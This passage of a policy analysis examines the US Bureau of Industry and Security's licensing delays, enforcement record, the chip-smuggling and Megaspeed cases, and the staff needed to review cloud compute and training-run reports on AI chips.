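Data from the Semiconductor Industry Association, one of the groups that distributed the CSIS survey, suggest that delays also affected exports to allies. Its members' licenses for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The person who defended the bureau to Bloomberg replied that chips for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average covers unusually sensitive exports, and comparing it with the 38-day average for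 all applications exaggerates the slowdown.

### Why licenses take longer

#### Too few staff

Several facts point to a staff shortage. By 2023 applications had grown far more than the number of licensing positions. In 2025 BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications, roughly matching the share of Export Administration employees who left. CSIS's respondents complained that applications wait a long time before BIS assigns an officer, and that too few officers understand semiconductors. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) links the slower pace to staff turnover, the shutdown and other factors.

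But the average had reached 60 days in 2024, before those departures. Heavier demand could explain the increase, since a modest rise in applications can quickly lengthen a queue when officers are already fully occupied. If BIS did process 40,700 applications in 2024, it handled about 7% more than in fiscal 2023. Other causes, such as more difficult cases, are also possible, and it is hard to tell which is right without the missing annual report.

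#### A stricter policy

Leaders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attribute the faster licensing under President Biden to rubber-stamping. Kessler told Congress that this extended even to sensitive technologies and companies on the Entity List. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for listed companies, most of them for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. BIS granted 16 new licenses for listed companies from April through December 2025.

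That is a large change in policy, and anyone who thinks the earlier approvals were a mistake should accept some delay as a result of correcting it. The evidence that BIS rubber-stamped applications in general is weaker. According to Estevez, BIS denied or returned about 30% of applications involving China in fiscal 2022 and spent nearly twice as long on them as on the average case. Applications for listed companies were also a small part of the work. Even if BIS had granted all 2,100 licenses in a single year, they would have made up less than 6% of a caseload the size of fiscal 2023's, and stricter treatment of Huawei does not explain delays in unrelated cases, such as the sale of sonar to Latin America.

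BIS can apply a strict policy quickly if it has already decided which kinds of export to refuse. Long delays are more likely when its leadership has not decided on a policy. CSIS's respondents described this situation, reporting that applications for China were stuck at the final stage while officers waited for guidance. Companies with China as a main market had a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, though the second group had only seven companies.

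#### Decisions held at the top

Transport Topics reports that Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license and has a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. Several people said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick often demanded the final say and had delayed chip licenses. People familiar with the matter said that when chip companies complained, Kessler told them to call him to get a license approved.

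The bureau handles more than a hundred licenses a day. At five minutes each, a hundred licenses would take one person more than eight hours, so Kessler must either let most of them through with very little review or leave some waiting. The person familiar with the bureau's operations denied the account of Lutnick's involvement, and agreed that the administration has taken more control over the agency's work but said this had not caused a backlog.

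#### Data that could settle the dispute

The Meeks and Issa bill would require BIS to report quarterly figures that could show which explanation matters most. These would include median and average processing times, the number of applications pending for 90 days or more, and the number at each stage. If BIS had received many applications but not started on them, that would suggest a staff shortage. If most were on hold, the policy would be the more likely cause. If many had a licensing officer's sign-off but not final approval, that would point to the bureau's leaders.

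Until BIS publishes such figures, the most plausible explanation is that both leadership decisions and staff losses caused the delays. Leadership ordered the February 2025 freeze before most of the staff losses could have had much effect. The longest waits for China licenses seem to result from unsettled policy and review by senior officials. Staff losses then made it harder to clear the backlog, including routine applications.

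More money would help only with the shortage of staff. CSIS recommends hiring more licensing officers with technical expertise, but it also recommends letting career staff decide routine cases, which would cost nothing. Sheppard Mullin notes that the 2027 budget request does not mention the license backlog, so hiring may have to wait. If finished applications are waiting for a senior official, hiring more officers will only increase the number waiting.

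The new applications from data centers with Chinese customers could run into all three problems, because they need technical reviewers, involve a policy that is only weeks old, and are sensitive enough to interest senior officials. At the 2025 average of 62 days, an operator already providing such services would have to apply by December 17, 2026 to get an answer by the February 17 deadline. At the 210-day median that CSIS found for companies selling to China, even an application filed on the day the rule took effect would not get an answer until June 2027.

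## Investigations, overseas checks and penalties

A compute report that pointed to a violation would go to Export Enforcement. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that its officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". BIS publishes the number of cases it finishes, but its annual report includes no figures for leads received or open investigations, so outsiders cannot measure the backlog he described.

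### From a lead to a case

Many leads come from the bureau's own monitoring. Export compliance specialists search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments and buyers, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Other leads come from tips, companies that disclose their own violations, and other agencies.

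Since February 2023, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force has put agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the FBI and Homeland Security in local teams with federal prosecutors. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023 lists 14 teams and seven criminal actions that year. In 2024 the strike force grew to 17 locations, and BIS counted 15 criminal cases.

A specialist who finds something worth pursuing opens an "investigative lead", or preliminary investigation, in the bureau's case system. A minor violation may end in a warning letter. A company that broke the rules usually settles, which can mean a fine, outside audits or a suspended ban on exporting. If BIS also takes the case to the Justice Department, the company can face both a settlement and a prosecution for the same conduct. A company can be added to the Entity List without a settlement or a prosecution.

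The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives these totals:

| Activity | Number, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| End-use checks | 1,840 |
| Shipments detained | 705 |
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Seizures | 232 |
| People and companies convicted | 65 |
| Administrative actions | 53 |

Only ten of the 53 administrative actions carried a fine. More than half barred people from exporting after a court had convicted them, and most of the others were temporary bans, largely on Russian airlines.

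BIS lists 63 of the 65 convictions individually, because courts sealed the other two. Of those 63, 28 concerned guns, gun parts or ammunition, mostly going to Mexico, the Caribbean and Canada. Two concerned technology for making or designing chips in China, and none concerned AI chips. BIS therefore has long experience of tracing smuggled goods, but at the end of fiscal 2025 it had little experience of taking an AI chip case to a conviction.

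The bureau also has experience with a reporting duty. American companies must tell it when a foreign customer asks them to join a boycott that the United States does not support. In fiscal 2025 they reported 2,166 such requests, 92% of which fell under exceptions in the rules. BIS settled one boycott case that year, for $44,750, and one of the three violations it alleged was a failure to report a request. The scheme may still be useful, because a company that has to report a request may be more likely to refuse it. But someone has to sort through the reports, nearly all of which concern harmless requests.

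### End-use checks

Most checks take place after the goods have arrived. A specialist chooses a shipment and notifies an export control officer, who visits the buyer. The specialist then recommends one of three ratings to a supervisor. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access. After an unfavorable rating, the specialist is supposed to open an investigative lead. Both unfavorable and unverified buyers go on an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of their future licenses.

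BIS made its 1,840 checks in 73 countries, and its own officers abroad carried out about 88% of them. If the 25 overseas officials did all of that work, each completed about 65 checks a year, or a little more than one a week. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment, roughly one for every 565 license applications BIS processed in calendar 2025.

The inspector general counted the checks made after shipment to China and Hong Kong:

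| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The last column makes coverage look worse than it is, because the export figures include ordinary goods that nobody would check. The number of checks also depends on whether foreign governments allow them. The increase in 2023 followed an October 2022 policy in which BIS threatened to restrict foreign companies whose governments blocked checks.

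BIS's handling of the checks after approval is more worrying. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in the case system when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Specialists had let the other 76 run past the bureau's deadlines for submitting results (ten days for a favorable result, five for any other), and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists had failed to open five investigative leads and to add the parties from 13 checks to the watch list.

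The auditors blamed weak supervision and a case system that cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors had to look up each check by hand. Overwork may have contributed, since busy specialists put off paperwork, but it does not explain why managers learned about the 99 open checks only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations for closer monitoring. It plans to replace its computer systems rather than add alerts to the current one.

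An earlier review, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), found similar problems with checks related to Russia and Belarus. The problems included weak methods for choosing high-risk shipments and a failure to complete action against potential violators. BIS agreed with four of the audit's six recommendations.

These audits are the closest available evidence of how BIS might handle compute reports. An open check concerns a named company that the bureau considered worth a visit, yet about one in seven was overdue or had never taken place. Compute reports would include many more harmless files, and a specialist would have less reason to remember any one of them. At the current rate, the 65 overseas officials in the 2027 budget request could complete about 4,200 checks a year, but the specialists would have more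 than twice as many results to rate and close.

Congress may also push for more checks. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on licensing for listed companies and on end-use checks, according to the law firm Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters should weigh impact of new BIS licensing transparency law* (2025) called the bureau "chronically understaffed" and expected the new scrutiny to lead to more checks, slower licensing and perhaps a request for more money.

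### What the penalty totals contain

Penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Administrative penalties, which BIS imposes itself, rose from $10 million to $108 million. Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution rose from $6 million to $216 million, two thirds of the 2025 total. Courts, not BIS, order these, often in cases that BIS investigates with other agencies.

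David Peters, who leads Export Enforcement, gives smaller figures for fiscal 2025 in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*: $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, or about $279 million in total. The $45 million difference arises mainly because the calendar year includes October to December 2025 and the fiscal year does not.

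Two cases made up about three quarters of the $324 million. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to a civil penalty of $95.3 million and received a criminal fine of $78.5 million. It had supplied a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and made purchases under another name. In the other case, a court ordered John Walker to forfeit $70.2 million and pay a $250,000 fine over helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. He was convicted of offenses such as aircraft fraud, using unqualified mechanics and money laundering, but BIS lists no export control violation among the charges.

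The Cadence figures may also overstate what the company paid. BIS suspended half of the civil penalty until Cadence paid its criminal fine, and agencies often credit one payment against another. Even without Cadence and Walker, the 2025 total would be about $80 million, five times the 2024 total.

Kessler told Congress about three large settlements together, but only Cadence belongs to the 2025 figure:

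| Company | Penalty | Conduct | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $95.3 million civil, plus $78.5 million criminal fine | 2015 to 2021 | July 2025 |
| Applied Materials | $252 million civil | 2021 and 2022 | February 2026 |
| Bosch | $36 million | Unclear | Probably 2026, and by July |

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, had shipped some of it to a listed Chinese company. Bosch's case concerned microelectronics and automotive software that reached a listed company. Kessler said that by July 2026 BIS had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. The Applied Materials settlement alone was 2.3 times the 2025 amount.

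Applied Materials was penalized about four years after the conduct at issue, and Cadence about ten years after its first sales and four years after its last. A rented cluster can train a large model in a few months, so a fine on this schedule might deter other suppliers but would come too late to stop the training.

#### Do larger penalties show greater capacity?

The size of a fine depends more on policy and on the value of the goods than on how much work the bureau did. In November 2024 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries agreed to pay $500,000 over shipments of $17.1 million of wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List, or about 3% of the wafers' value. Cadence's civil penalty was about 210% of the value of its exports. BIS accused Cadence, but not GlobalFoundries, of acting with knowledge. Still, an agency can change its fines substantially within that range without hiring anyone.

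Starting from 2024 also makes the increase look larger. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments called it an 18-fold increase "over the Biden administration", but their figures compare one year with the year before. They leave out BIS's largest stand-alone penalty, $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate, which was imposed in April 2023 under President Biden.

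Counts of cases are a better measure of capacity, and they grew far less. Indictments rose 45%, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. That is a real increase, especially for a bureau that was losing staff, but many of these cases must have begun in earlier years. Some of the extra effort may also have come from the FBI and other partners.

The administration can reasonably reply that fines are meant to deter, and that a company will take a $252 million settlement more seriously than several small ones. Peters wants higher limits. The statute's fixed limit, adjusted for inflation, is now about $374,000 per violation, while the law on military exports allows up to $1.2 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could raise fines further, and that government training and outreach have slowed at the same time. Heavier fines would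 give companies more reason to file accurate compute reports, but BIS would still need as many people to find the inaccurate ones.

### Smuggled AI servers

Chip smuggling cases are the closest BIS has to a case about computing power. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. The prosecutors allege that the men used false documents and a pass-through company, and sent the servers through Southeast Asia. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes officials who said the men also set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. These are allegations, and one of the three was still a fugitive when the government announced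 the charges.

The announcement credits the FBI's investigation, while BIS describes its own agents as co-leaders of the case. It is unclear which agency noticed the scheme first or how. Paperwork and physical inspection can both fail against people who prepare for them. If the allegation about dummy servers is true, an inspector who counted machines would have found the right number. Inspecting a rented cluster is harder, because the machines can be real and in the right place while the customer logs in from another country.

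A second large case followed in October. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, for allegedly sending AI servers to China through third countries with false paperwork. The FBI, Defense Department investigators and BIS worked on the case. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

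With this cooperation, the government can put more people on a large chip case than BIS could from its own 299 enforcement positions. FBI agents can follow money and people without any increase in the BIS budget. But they still depend on BIS to determine whether an item needed a license, and they are unlikely to spend time on routine filings with no sign of a crime.

### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

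The most disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the two departments' joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026), BIS opened the case in 2024 after it found suspicious activity through its own monitoring. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Prosecutors had announced no charges by December 1, 2026.

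Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site.

The case became a national scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang. US intelligence agencies had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a New York Times report cited in *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Beijing denies this, and the Justice Department has made no such finding. Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship. Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month at President Trump's urging, and members of both parties objected (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*).

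#### The allegations about BIS

Some of the questions concern Nvidia's access to the investigators. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a compilation of press reports, summarizes what unnamed officials told the New York Times. They said Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025, saying Kessler had allowed the company to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce reportedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Commerce told Newsweek that Kessler had not authorized Nvidia to contact the investigators.

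On these facts, the handover itself is not strong evidence of interference. Prosecutors often ask another agency to pause so that two investigations do not get in each other's way, and the reported emails show career staff turning Nvidia down.

On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader allegation from insiders that Lutnick and his deputies impeded several investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. BIS agents work with the FBI on chip cases anyway, so turning to it does not prove that anyone blocked them. Senators plan to question Lutnick about the chip sales, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026), and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January,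 are preparing their own investigations.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, and that "Commerce has the pen". Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on November 17, about 17 months after the visit. The need to keep the criminal investigation secret could not explain the delay, because Megaspeed had known about the government's interest since agents interviewed its chief executive. Officials might have doubted the evidence, but to list the company they needed only a reasonable belief that it posed a significant risk.

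#### What the case suggests about reports

BIS found Megaspeed without a compute report and completed the early steps of the investigation with its existing staff. A report might have saved time, since at least four months passed between BIS opening the case and requesting Nvidia's sales records. That request took the least work of any step, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month later. The joint statement does not say that the request caused this, but a supplier has good reason to drop a customer once investigators ask about it. BIS could send similar letters about suspicious compute reports with little effort. However, Nvidia's decision did not bind other sellers, whereas adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have.

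*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule on data centers as the government's first policy response to the affair. Two weeks later, shortly before Jensen Huang was due to testify to the Senate, Nvidia expanded its own export control program (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). BIS had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years by then, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the main reason the rule took so long.

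### The stalled Entity List

BIS added 463 parties to the Entity List in 2022, 465 in 2023 and 142 in 2025. In the July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren wrote that BIS had made no additions since October 9, 2025. She also asked why there were only "four additions" in 2026, apparently referring to four regulatory notices of other kinds. She cited a June Reuters report that officials had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 firms that the government considered security risks.

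It is unclear whether BIS listed anyone between August and early December 2026. Megaspeed was not on the list in mid-November, which suggests that even a prominent case had not ended the pause.

A shortage of staff could explain a decline in additions, but not more than nine months without any. Each addition needs a file of evidence, a decision by the interagency committee and a published rule, and BIS has lost some of its most experienced rule writers. The long government shutdown in late 2025 would also have delayed some cases. Losing a fifth of the staff might cut additions by a fifth, or even by half. But BIS managed 185 additions in 2013, when Export Enforcement had far fewer positions, and 142 in 2025 despite many departures. If the Reuters report is right, officials had also already done much of the research on the firms they held back.

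The timing points to policy toward China. BIS issued its affiliates rule, which covers companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, on September 29, 2025, and suspended it on November 10. JD Supra's *Export Controls & Sanctions* links the suspension to industry objections, but the suspension was also a US commitment in the trade truce that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping reached that autumn. Miller & Chevalier describe a wider shift in this period toward using export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security.

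One argument for such restraint is that China can answer new listings by cutting off minerals that American factories need. The export control law also allows the government to consider foreign policy, and an administration may decide that a stable truce is worth more than adding another hundred names to a list that shell companies can evade. But companies the government itself considers dangerous can then keep buying many American goods without a license.

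For compute reports, the pause in listings matters more than the number of agents. Listing is one of the few actions BIS could take quickly against a foreign customer who rents chips, because BIS does not have to prove a violation or wait for a court. A report that exposed such a customer might justify a listing on its own. While the pause lasts, the report would probably only add another firm to those already waiting to be listed.

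## Analyzing compute reports and the work it would take

Before officials can act on a compute report, for example by listing a company, an analyst has to turn it into a finding. BIS has little experience doing this for computing power, and no rule in force requires cloud providers to report on their customers in large numbers. Most of the examples and workload figures below are therefore invented.

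### Reading a cloud customer report

Suppose a cloud provider reports that a Singapore software company has rented 1,024 H100 chips in a Malaysian data center for 90 days to run customer-service chatbots. The chips total about 16 million TPP, which is above the threshold in the November rule, so it matters whether the customer is really Chinese.

The analyst first confirms that the company exists. Singapore's registry lists its registration number, address and directors, which the analyst compares with the payment details, email domain and internet addresses in the report. If another company paid the bill, or most logins come from Shenzhen, the report deserves a closer look. Neither fact proves much alone, since parent companies often pay their subsidiaries' bills and engineers travel.

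Checking ownership takes longer, partly because the rules use different tests. The January 2024 proposal set a 25% threshold for owners, while the November rule depends on headquarters and also tells companies to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" from the restricted countries. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore firm, the Chinese company's economic share is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it holds a majority at each link and is probably the ultimate parent. A reviewer who multiplied the percentages and looked for a majority would wrongly clear the customer.

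Next the analyst searches for the same customer in other filings. Names are unreliable for this because one Chinese character can appear as "Hua" in a mainland company's name and "Wah" in its Hong Kong affiliate's, and many firms also use an unrelated English name. Registration numbers work better, but a new shell company has a new number. The search matters because several small rentals may belong to one customer. Three firms that each rent 300 H100s in one data center use about 4.7 million TPP each and 14.2 million in total. If all three have the same parent in Beijing, the analyst should ask whether they are one customer.

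BIS then has to check the report against records of chip shipments and licenses. American export declarations cover goods that leave the United States, but many AI servers go straight from factories in Asia to their buyers. For those, BIS may need the seller's own records, as it did with Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. If a provider reports renting out 5,000 chips at once and the sellers' records show deliveries of 3,000, the provider got the other 2,000 somewhere else. If the provider reports fewer chips than the sellers delivered, the gap is harder to interpret, because the missing chips could be idle, in use by the provider itself, or in China. License records show whether the government has previously denied a license to the customer or an affiliate, and what conditions apply to the chips.

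#### Does the stated use fit the computing power?

The number of operations a group of chips can perform is roughly

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

For the Singapore company, 1,024 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, close to the amount DeepSeek needed to train V3. But the customer says it is running chatbots, so the analyst should also work out how many conversations the chips could handle. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so it performs about 74 billion operations per token. Chips serving users often run well below their peak speed. At 10%, the cluster could produce about 1.4 million tokens a second, enough for nearly 120 million conversations of 1,000 tokens every day. A large online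 retailer's supplier might need part of that capacity, but a two-year-old company with 30 employees and no well-known clients probably does not.

The calculation gives the analyst a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that the customer is training a model. The provider's usage data would help more. Traditional training keeps chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while chatbot traffic rises and falls with the users' day. But much recent training has a model write large numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, which can look a lot like serving users. A customer could also run some real chatbots to disguise the training.

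Finally, the analyst has to decide whether to close the report, question the provider or pass the case to an agent. A letter to the provider takes little effort and clears up many innocent anomalies, such as a typing error in the number of chips. It may also alert the customer, who can then move the work to another provider before anyone investigates further.

### Reading a training-run report

When an American AI developer reports its own training run, the analyst can confirm the developer's identity in minutes and spend nearly all the effort on the technical content. Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10^26 operations that took 60 days on 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that run would need about 244,000 H100s. The developer may have used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed and lowers the number to about 122,000. It may also have used a second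 site or counted operations differently. An analyst who understands training can resolve this with two or three questions, but someone without that background might not notice the discrepancy.

Judging the red-team results requested in the September 2024 proposal would be different work from checking arithmetic, and BIS does not appear to do it. Pressed on whether the bureau had itself analyzed a model's risks, Kessler said that this work is done elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to S&P Global. BIS could therefore collect a developer's report and have CAISI assess the parts on dangerous capabilities. That division is sensible, but CAISI's assessment would help only if BIS received it while it could still ask the developer for more detail.

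The January 2024 proposal would have required reports on foreign cloud customers' training runs. For each report, an analyst would have had to trace an unfamiliar company's ownership and assess the training. With the proposal's 15-day deadline, BIS could have received some reports before a run finished, but that would have helped only if someone read them promptly.

### Searching the government's records

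Most of these steps require searches across the bureau's scattered records. GAO described the main systems for licensing, to which companies' filing site should be added:

| System | What it holds or does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP-R | Takes in license applications and classification requests | Companies and BIS |
| CUESS, unclassified | Processes license applications inside BIS | BIS; other departments only at times, such as during long outages of USXPORTS |
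| USXPORTS, classified | Sends applications to Defense, Energy and State and returns their recommendations | BIS and those departments |
| SharePoint website, classified | Stores background reports on foreign parties and other documents created since 2016 | BIS; other departments on request and approval |
| Classified email | Carries further material before meetings on disputed applications | BIS and the other departments |

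Defense officials told GAO that they had intended USXPORTS to be the official licensing database for every agency. BIS instead processes cases in CUESS and uses USXPORTS to refer them. Only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy can open the website that holds the bureau's background reports.

The bureau's own analysts can reach more of these records, but the split between classified and unclassified systems would still slow their work on compute reports. Companies would send their reports through an unclassified channel, while some of the best information about their customers is classified. An analyst would have to copy the names to the classified system to compare them. If the search found something, the analyst could not simply write it in the unclassified file or tell the cloud provider why BIS was asking about a customer. Records of investigations and end-use checks are in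 yet another system, which inspectors found could not alert anyone to an overdue check.

#### Replacing the systems

The tools have been a known weakness for years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in 2022 that outdated technology held back the bureau's enforcement analysts and that better data tools would make them much more productive. BIS requested $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin a broader modernization, but Congress kept the bureau's total funding flat that year and the administration then withheld part of it. BIS told GAO that it was making incremental improvements as resources allowed. It also said that letting documents pass from CUESS to USXPORTS and creating a dedicated portal for classified information would help. BIS cannot fix the whole problem alone, because the Defense Department would be responsible for any new information-sharing functions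 in USXPORTS.

Some visible changes affect the companies that file more than the analysts who read the filings. Crowell & Moring's *SNAP-R Legacy Site to Be Decommissioned June 30* (2025) told exporters that SNAP-R was moving to a new site and that each user's account had to move individually. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Unified Portal Launched for Defense Export License Applications* describes USXPORTS.gov, a joint portal of the Commerce, State and Defense Departments where the public can search for the status of certain defense export applications. Neither change lets an analyst search across the government's records in one place.

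Representative Jason Crow (2026) proposed a more thorough replacement in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*. The amendment calls for a unified system that manages cases and analyzes outside trade data, along with tools for tracing supply chains and finding shell companies. These features are close to what an analyst would need for cloud customer reports. CongressDocket, a site that summarizes legislation, describes very similar provisions in a House bill, H.R. 4920. The Crow amendment would authorize $25 million a year through fiscal 2029, about seven times what BIS requested for 2025. But the money would come from the bureau's own appropriation, so without a larger budget BIS would have to take more than a tenth of its 2026 funding from other work. It is unclear whether the amendment or the bill has become law.

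#### Sharing company data

Federal agencies face few legal obstacles to sharing reports with each other. The Export Control Reform Act calls for "seamless access to and sharing of" export control information among the national security and foreign policy agencies. A privacy notice on the Bureau of Industry and Security's filing site tells users that other federal agencies may receive their information for licensing policy, enforcement and other matters of mutual interest. When an analyst cannot see a relevant file, a missing user account is a more likely cause than a legal restriction.

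Sharing outside the government is much harder, because the Act keeps companies' filings confidential. If one cloud provider reports a suspicious customer, BIS cannot routinely warn the other providers that the customer may try next. It could ask each of them about the customer, but asking would itself reveal some information. Developers' quarterly reports would have come under the Defense Production Act, which has its own confidentiality rule and criminal penalties for officials who willfully break it. Those penalties could make officials cautious about passing a report to CAISI unless the two offices had already agreed on terms.

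### How many people would it take?

A simple estimate of the staff needed for compute reports is:

staff = reports × (sorting hours + share escalated × hours per escalated case) ÷ productive hours per person

An escalated case is one that needs research beyond the first reading. Suppose BIS receives 20,000 cloud customer reports a year, about two thirds of the number of license applications it processed in 2025. Assume also that sorting takes half an hour per report, that 5% need another 40 hours each, and that each employee has 1,500 productive hours a year after leave, training and meetings. The work comes to 50,000 hours:

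20,000 × (0.5 + 0.05 × 40) ÷ 1,500 ≈ 33 people

Export Administration had the same number of technical staff to support criminal investigations in 2025. At the bureau's average pay, 33 people would cost about $5.3 million a year before benefits and equipment, or a little over 2% of its 2026 budget. Congress could easily afford that. Finding the right people would be harder, though many of the 33 could be ownership researchers rather than engineers.

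The share escalated affects the result more than any other doubtful assumption:

| Share escalated | Cases a year | Hours a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 18,000 | 12 |
| 2% | 400 | 26,000 | 17 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 33 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 90,000 | 60 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 170,000 | 113 |

Sorting takes 10,000 hours, or the work of about seven people, in every row. The rest of the work comes from cases that someone decided to pursue. A manager with 12 people could therefore keep up with 20,000 reports by escalating only 1% of them, whether or not the other 99% were harmless. An outsider could not distinguish this office from one that had carefully judged 99% of its reports to be in order.

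GAO recommends including risk factors in a staffing model, and this formula has none. It doesn't account for timing, for example. If all 20,000 reports arrived on the same annual deadline, 33 people doing nothing else would need almost two and a half months just to sort them. A report on a 60-day rental could be out of date before anyone read it.

#### A few long reports instead

Quarterly filings from AI developers would take far less work in total. Assume that an analyst spends 40 hours on each of the 60 filings a year that BIS expected, and that half need another 80 hours of questions and follow-up:

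60 × (40 + 0.5 × 80) ÷ 1,500 ≈ 3 people

That is 4,800 hours a year, nearly as much time as BIS expected the companies to spend on the reports. If the number of companies rose from 15 to 60 because training runs had grown, BIS would need about 13 people, still far fewer than for the 20,000 shorter reports. But the analysts would have to understand large training runs, and if BIS had only three, losing one would remove a third of its capacity.

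Exclusion notes should fall between these two cases. If companies file 1,000 notes a year, each takes an hour to check, and 5% need another 40 hours each, the work would occupy two people. Companies may file several times as many notes if they file one for every delivery, but the analyst could then group the notes by data center and check the buyer once.

### Mostly false alarms

Even a good screening method produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 reports concern real violations. Screening catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 19,980:

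| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other reports | 400 | 19,580 | 19,980 |
| Total | 418 | 19,582 | 20,000 |

Only 18 of the 418 flags, about 4%, are real. In general, if *p* is the share of reports that concern violations, *s* the share of violations the screening catches and *f* the share of other reports it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are real = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

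At 40 hours each, the 418 flagged cases would take about 16,700 hours. Including the 10,000 hours of sorting, BIS would spend nearly 1,500 hours, a full year of one person's work, for each real violation it found. That could be worthwhile if the typical violation were a Chinese military laboratory training a large model, but it would be hard to justify if it were a reseller filling in the wrong address.

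Catching more violations would barely change the proportion of flags that are real. If the screening found all 20 violations instead of 18, the proportion would be just under 5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%. Collecting fewer harmless reports would also raise it. If a rule brought in 2,000 reports that contained the same 20 violations, about 31% of the flags would be real without any improvement in the screening.

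A quick second check would also help. Suppose an analyst spends an hour looking up each flagged customer's ownership and license history. If this clears 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the real cases, about 57 flagged customers remain, of which 17 are real cases. The total work, including sorting, falls from about 26,700 hours to 12,700, or from 18 people to between eight and nine. But an hour is realistic only if the analyst can search all the records in one place. If the analyst has to use several logins and request access, the check could take a day, and most of the saving would disappear.

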